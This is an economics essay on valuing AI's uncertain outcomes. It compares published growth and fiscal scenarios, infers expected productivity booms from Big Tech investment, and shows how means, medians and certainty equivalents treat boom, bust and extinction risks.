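Suppose a software company with the standard claim's payments has a 2% chance each year of becoming obsolete. If this risk is unrelated to the state of the economy, r stays at 8% and the company is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.02) = 14.3. Suppose instead that it becomes obsolete only in a slump that cuts the typical investor's consumption by 25%. With γ = 2, a dollar in the slump is worth 1.78 times as much to that investor. By the rare-disaster formula, the risk premium is 2% × 0.78 = 1.56 percentage points. If nothing else in r changes, the company is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.02 + 0.0156)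 = 11.7.

Palihapitiya's prediction of a permanently higher equity premium therefore requires AI to hurt many companies and their owners at the same time. Rapid turnover among companies wouldn't be enough if gains on investors' other shares offset their losses.

Adding the full 3.6 points to r gives the same 11.7, but as with extinction risk, this holds only if the danger is permanent. A company that faces the danger for only the next ten years is worth 15.2.

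## Macroeconomic forecasts with extreme outcomes

Macroeconomic forecasters face the same choice that Damodaran put to investors, whether to only describe an extreme scenario or also estimate its probability. Most only describe it. The Dallas Fed chart by Wynne and Derr projects US output per person to 2050 in four scenarios. The first extends the trend of 1.9% annual growth. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to that growth rate for a decade, the low end of Goldman Sachs's range of 0.3 to 3 points for AI's effect. In the third, a benign singularity, machines learn to produce everything and output rises steeply. The fourth shows human extinction. Wynne and Derr don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they see little evidence for putting much weight on the two extremes and find the second scenario more reasonable.

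Giving extreme outcomes even a little weight would matter, because the AI gain on the second line is small. If output per person is $85,000 now, the trend takes it to about $139,000 by 2050, and AI adds about $4,200. A 3% chance of extinction by 2050 would cancel that gain in expected output, even with extinction counted only as zero output. The AI researchers' median answer of 0.05% a year amounts to a 1.3% chance by 2050, enough to cancel almost half the gain. A 1% chance that growth jumps to 10% a year from 2030 would raise expected output in 2050 by 4%, more than the whole AI gain.

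### Scenarios without probabilities

More detailed scenarios have the same gap. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models an economy as a large set of tasks. AI takes over or speeds up a growing share of the cognitive tasks, and office workers who lose their jobs have to look for work elsewhere. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

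Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks people still do limit total output. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI did a quarter of all work at no cost and people moved to the other three-quarters, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.75², or about 1.8, however good the AI was. Research also depends on physical tasks, which is one reason faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. The model can't produce explosive growth, and they regard its innovation effect as a likely lower bound.

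They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect of AI. The median answers, put into the model, give roughly the middle scenario.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through four scenarios for government debt over thirty years. They start from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections, which include only 0.1 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth from AI over the next decade. They add another 0.5 points in three scenarios and 1 point in the fourth.

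| Scenario | Extra GDP | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% by 2030 | unemployment up 0.1 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% by 2030 | 4% fewer cognitive jobs |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32% by 2030 | nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |
| Dynan and colleagues, first and second | 16% after 30 years | no job losses |
| Dynan and colleagues, third | 16% after 30 years | 2% fewer workers |
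| Dynan and colleagues, fourth | 35% after 30 years | 6% fewer workers |

The effects of AI-driven growth depend on who receives the income as well as on the total. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Output would be 32% higher than without AI, but workers as a group would earn about 1% less (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99). In the first scenario of Dynan and colleagues, everyone gains in proportion, and federal debt after thirty years would be 39 points of GDP below the 175% that the CBO projects. In the second, debt would be 49 points below the projection because the richest fifth get all the gains and pay higher tax rates on them. The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth, but debt would again be only 49 points below the projection, because all the gains go to owners of capital, whose income from it is taxed less. If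 those gains were taxed at the richest fifth's average rate, the reduction would be 94 points.

These debt figures also depend on interest rates, which the CBO expects to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If rates didn't rise at all, debt in the first scenario would be a further 12 points lower. The CBO's assumption is open to doubt, because bond yields have so far tended to fall around AI releases.

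GDP is higher in every row of the table, so any weighted average of the rows also shows a gain. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial disruption. Dynan and colleagues consider it "exceedingly difficult" to assign probabilities to their scenarios. That is fair, but people who set budgets still have to choose how much to prepare for each scenario, and including the omitted losses would change the outlook. If a disaster permanently cut output by 30%, federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 144% without any new borrowing.

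The same applies to the extreme scenario for 2030. A 24% chance of extinction along the way would cancel its 32% gain in expected output. With log utility and Jones's value of life, a chance of 4.4% would be enough. (This counts only the gain reached by 2030 and not the growth that might follow.)

### Inferring a boom from company spending

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, attach probabilities to their scenarios. They reason that companies would not spend so much on AI unless they expected it to pay, so the amount spent shows how large a gain the companies expect.

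Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026, mostly from the companies themselves, add up to $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027 from signed contracts, leases and similar disclosures, because none of the five has published a forecast for that year. This would equal 3.4% of US GDP, though some of the spending is abroad. Telecom investment in the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

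The model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. AI productivity has rare booms, the mirror image of rare disasters. Each year, it multiplies by a factor B with probability p. A company keeps buying equipment until the last server earns just enough to cover its cost, which is 15% a year for investors plus 25% for depreciation. After a boom each server earns more, so the amount of capital worth owning also multiplies by B. One can therefore infer B from the growth of the capital stock, whatever return investors require.

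Wachter and Wachter assume that the spending of 2022 only replaced old equipment, so the companies had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of AI capital. Suppose a boom led them to raise this to 620 × B in 2024 and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Their spending over the four years, in billions of dollars, would be

620 × (B − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × B = 620 × (1.75B − 0.75).

The actual and forecast total for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which gives B = 2.7.

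In the year of a boom, AI output rises by only 93% because the companies haven't yet had time to add capital. Once they have, output reaches 2.7 times its level before the boom. The AI sector produced about 3.1% of total output before the boom, so GDP increases by about 3.1% × (2.7 − 1), or 5%. The economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated, based on the tasks that AI can do, that productivity would rise by about 0.7% over ten years.

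Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. After n booms in total, the extra GDP is roughly 3.1% × (Bⁿ − 1). The table gives their exact figures. Its last two columns show how much returns would change with γ = 3 and a 4% yearly chance of more booms after 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Risk-free rate | Equity premium |
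|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (no further boom) | 25% | 5% | 8% | +0.18 points | +0.03 points |
| Transformative (one more) | 50% | 20% | 19% | +0.37 | +0.16 |
| Singularity (two more) | 25% | 58% | 39% | +0.55 | +0.61 |
| AI is the whole economy | – | – | 100% | +0.53 | +3.14 |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the singularity scenario, whereas the abstract gives 58. The formula supports the larger figure. (The 40 may be a mix-up with AI's share of output, which is 39%.)

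With these probabilities, the expected gain by 2030 is 26%. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% annual chance because it makes each year's outcome as uncertain as possible, but this is a convention, not evidence about AI. If the chance were 10% a year, the three scenarios would have probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%, and the expected gain would be 8.5%. A 50% chance also could not last, because AI productivity would then grow by an expected 85% a year, far above the 15% rate at which investors discount it, and AI companies would have infinite value.

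### Long-run growth and the equity premium

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of a boom, p, from share prices. The S&P 500 pays dividends of about 1% of its price, and they put the real discount rate r at about 8%. The constant-growth formula then implies that dividends must grow at about 7% a year. Booms that multiply productivity by 2.7 produce this growth on average if p is 4%.

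This is the weakest step because companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, so dividends understate what investors receive. If we instead use the multiple in Palihapitiya's essay, about 21 times free cash flow, the same formula gives growth of 3%. Ordinary economic growth could account for most of that without any booms.

The long-term growth rate of about 7% in the abstract is the expected growth rate of the AI sector. The whole economy would approach that rate only as AI came to produce nearly everything. In the moderate scenario, the expected gain in GDP rises from 5% in 2030 to 30% in 2050, or about one percentage point a year. That average comes from a minority of favorable simulations. In 44% of the simulations, no further boom occurs in those twenty years and the gain stays at about 5%.

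The three-point rise in the equity premium needs a similar qualification. In the model everyone gains from a boom, so shares pay off most when people are already rich, and investors require a higher average return. If total consumption jumps by a factor J, the premium rises by about

p × (J − 1) × (1 − J^(−γ)).

When AI is the whole economy, J is 1.93 in the year of the boom, and with p = 4% and γ = 3 the formula gives 3.2 points, close to the exact 3.14. When AI produces only 8% of output, J is 1.05 and the premium hardly changes, because both brackets shrink with the boom. The three-point rise in the abstract is therefore a distant limit. In the three scenarios for 2030, the premium rises by between 0.03 and 0.6 points.

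The last bracket can't exceed 1, so the premium for a boom is never more than the boom's expected gain, while the premium for a disaster has no such limit. If most households miss out on a boom, as in Chen's model, the premium on AI shares falls.

### Do managers invest rationally?

The results so far depend on managers being right about AI. In slides on the paper, Wachter and Wachter call the 2.7-fold jump a lower bound on what managers must believe. If managers are too optimistic, it is an upper bound on the true gain. They note that telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than later demand justified. They write that if the AI boom fails to arrive, current spending will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

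In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, many fund managers thought companies were overinvesting, but 53% believed that AI was already raising productivity (Fortune, 2025). Both views can be true, since companies can spend too much on a technology that works.

A race to dominate the market could have this effect even if every manager is sensible about the technology. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $300 billion to a single winner, and each thinks it has a one-in-three chance of winning. Each can justify spending $100 billion, so together they spend $500 billion. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied jumps range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from very little. These results show that each company's plans require a large boom, but not that all five plans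 can succeed.

The next table uses the same shortcut, 3.1% × (B − 1), to test how much the result depends on the spending data.

| Calculation | Productivity jump B | Extra GDP without further booms |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 | 5.2% |
| Without the estimate for 2027 | 2.0 | 3.0% |
| Only half of the spending is justified | 1.6 | 1.7% |
| Capital added up year by year | 3.5 | 7.7% |

The 2027 estimate is 44% of the total, so the result depends heavily on a year for which the companies have given no forecast. If half of the spending is a mistake, the gain falls by two-thirds, because part of any spending just replaces old equipment. The gain is larger in the last row. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies added all the extra capital in 2024, but most of the spending comes later and will have depreciated less by the end of 2027.

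Managers may also be too cautious, in which case the true gain would be larger than their spending implies. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amodei's prediction of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would require about one more boom than the singularity scenario contains. Official statistics can't yet settle the question, because the boom appears in the investment figures but not yet in the productivity figures.

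### If the investment boom ends

By the year-by-year calculation, the five companies will own about $2,160 billion of AI capital at the end of 2027. If AI productivity had never jumped, only $620 billion of it would be worth having. At 25% depreciation, the companies could then go more than four years without buying equipment before they needed to replace any.

For the United States, the direct damage might still be modest. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) simulated the data-centre boom in FRB/US, a 284-equation model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one point of that went on imports, which add nothing to US output, so the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6%. If both reversed,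 growth would be about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, far too little to cause a recession.

If AI spending fell, countries that make the equipment would lose orders. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the forecasting firm Capital Economics agrees with Furman about the United States, provided demand for AI services holds up, but considers Taiwan and South Korea more exposed. According to Cailian Press, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, similarly warned in June that a reversal of AI spending could push some economies into recession.

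In FRB/US, a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, but debt makes that symmetry doubtful. When share prices rise, borrowers repay their loans, but when prices fall, some default and lenders cut credit to everyone else. Cailian Press reported that Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund, speaking at the European Central Bank's forum in Portugal, was most worried about borrowing by both the technology companies and the investors who buy their shares.

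The BIS has also criticised circular financing, in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI laboratories that then commit to buying their chips or computing power. Quartz (2026) reported that the terms are often poorly disclosed and that companies may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the buildout needs investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with debt funding a growing share.

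Finance experts disagree about the danger. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) gives answers from a panel run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center:

- On whether so much AI investment puts the wider economy at risk, Loretta Mester agreed, pointing to the cloud companies' debts and their weight in share indexes. Steve Kaplan also agreed but thought the expected benefits well worth it. John Cochrane disagreed, because the worst dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as wars and financial crises.
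- On circular financing, Darrell Duffie thought it makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker thought it makes a crisis less likely, because chip suppliers bear losses that would otherwise fall on banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey was uncertain, but noted that Nvidia's lending to customers is small compared with its cash flow.

Parker's argument holds only while the suppliers are sound. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) cites an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion of corporate commitments. Slok also thinks AI could cause a recession if it succeeds, because people who lose their jobs to it would spend less, much as in the Citrini scenario.

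The same Econbrowser article reports the Clark Center's latest survey of macroeconomists, from the end of November 2026. They expect growth to continue, and their most common answer for when the next recession will start is 2029 or later. They think the most likely cause of that recession is a collapse in AI spending, a risk that their median growth forecast does not show.

### A ten-year forecast with both tails

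A hypothetical forecast shows how much a single number can hide. Suppose there is an 85% chance that output grows at 2% a year for ten years, a 10% chance that it grows at 10%, and a 5% chance that a disaster leaves it at half the level that 2% growth would have reached. This amounts to a 15% chance of very powerful AI, which goes badly one time in three. With growth compounded once a year, output ends at 1.22, 2.59 or 0.61 times today's level. The mean is

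0.85 × 1.22 + 0.10 × 2.59 + 0.05 × 0.61 = 1.33,

while the median is 1.22, the same as if AI did nothing.

The certainty equivalent is the certain outcome that people would find exactly as good as the gamble. If consumption moves in line with output, then for γ above 1 it is

(expected value of c^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

With γ = 4, c^(−3) is 0.55, 0.06 and 4.42 in the three outcomes. Its expected value is 0.70, so the certainty equivalent is 0.70^(−1/3) = 1.13.

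| Summary of the forecast | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Equivalent steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.33 | 2.9% a year |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | 1.27 | 2.4% |
| Median | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 4 | 1.13 | 1.2% |

AI therefore improves the outlook for people with log utility (γ = 1) and worsens it for people with γ = 4, even though both groups assign the same probabilities. With γ = 2, the effects of the boom and the disaster almost exactly cancel. With γ = 4, removing the disaster would raise the certainty equivalent from 1.13 to 1.26, whereas removing the boom would lower it only to 1.10. A household that gets none of the boom's gains but suffers fully in the disaster also has a certainty equivalent of 1.10.

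The median reflects almost none of this. If the chance of disaster rose from 5% to 40%, and the chance of the ordinary outcome fell by the same amount, the median would still be 1.22, though the mean would fall to 1.11. A forecast range can also miss the disaster. The macroeconomists in the Clark Center's survey also give their 10th and 90th percentiles, but a disaster with a 5% probability lies below the 10th percentile, which in this example is again 1.22.

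An investment bust of the size Furman simulated would have little effect either. Even if it were certain and output never recovered, it would lower the ordinary outcome only from 1.22 to 1.21. It would still matter for next year's growth and for shareholders, and if disappointing AI caused it, both the boom and the disaster would become less likely for some years.

### Why GDP cannot measure extinction

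If the 5% outcome is extinction instead of a halving of output, expected total output falls only from 1.33 to 1.30, because in GDP terms, extinction removes just the remaining half of output. Output per person is undefined when there are no people, so a forecaster who averages it over the futures with survivors gets 1.36, which makes the outlook appear better than it did when the 5% outcome was a halving of output.

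| Measure | 5% chance that output halves | 5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total output | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Expected output per person, if anyone survives | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Median total output | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 4, with a year of life worth 6 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

The last row adds Jones's constant to utility. People would be as well off with a certain 11% cut in today's consumption as with this forecast, even though it includes a 10% chance of great wealth. With log utility the figure is 0.96, which is still worse than no growth. (Both figures describe year ten alone and leave out everything after it.)

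No adjustment to GDP can measure the value of being alive, but forecasters can publish the probability of extinction separately from a GDP forecast that assumes people survive, and let readers judge that value themselves. A reader who considers extinction twice as bad as Jones does could then replace 0.89 with 0.75.
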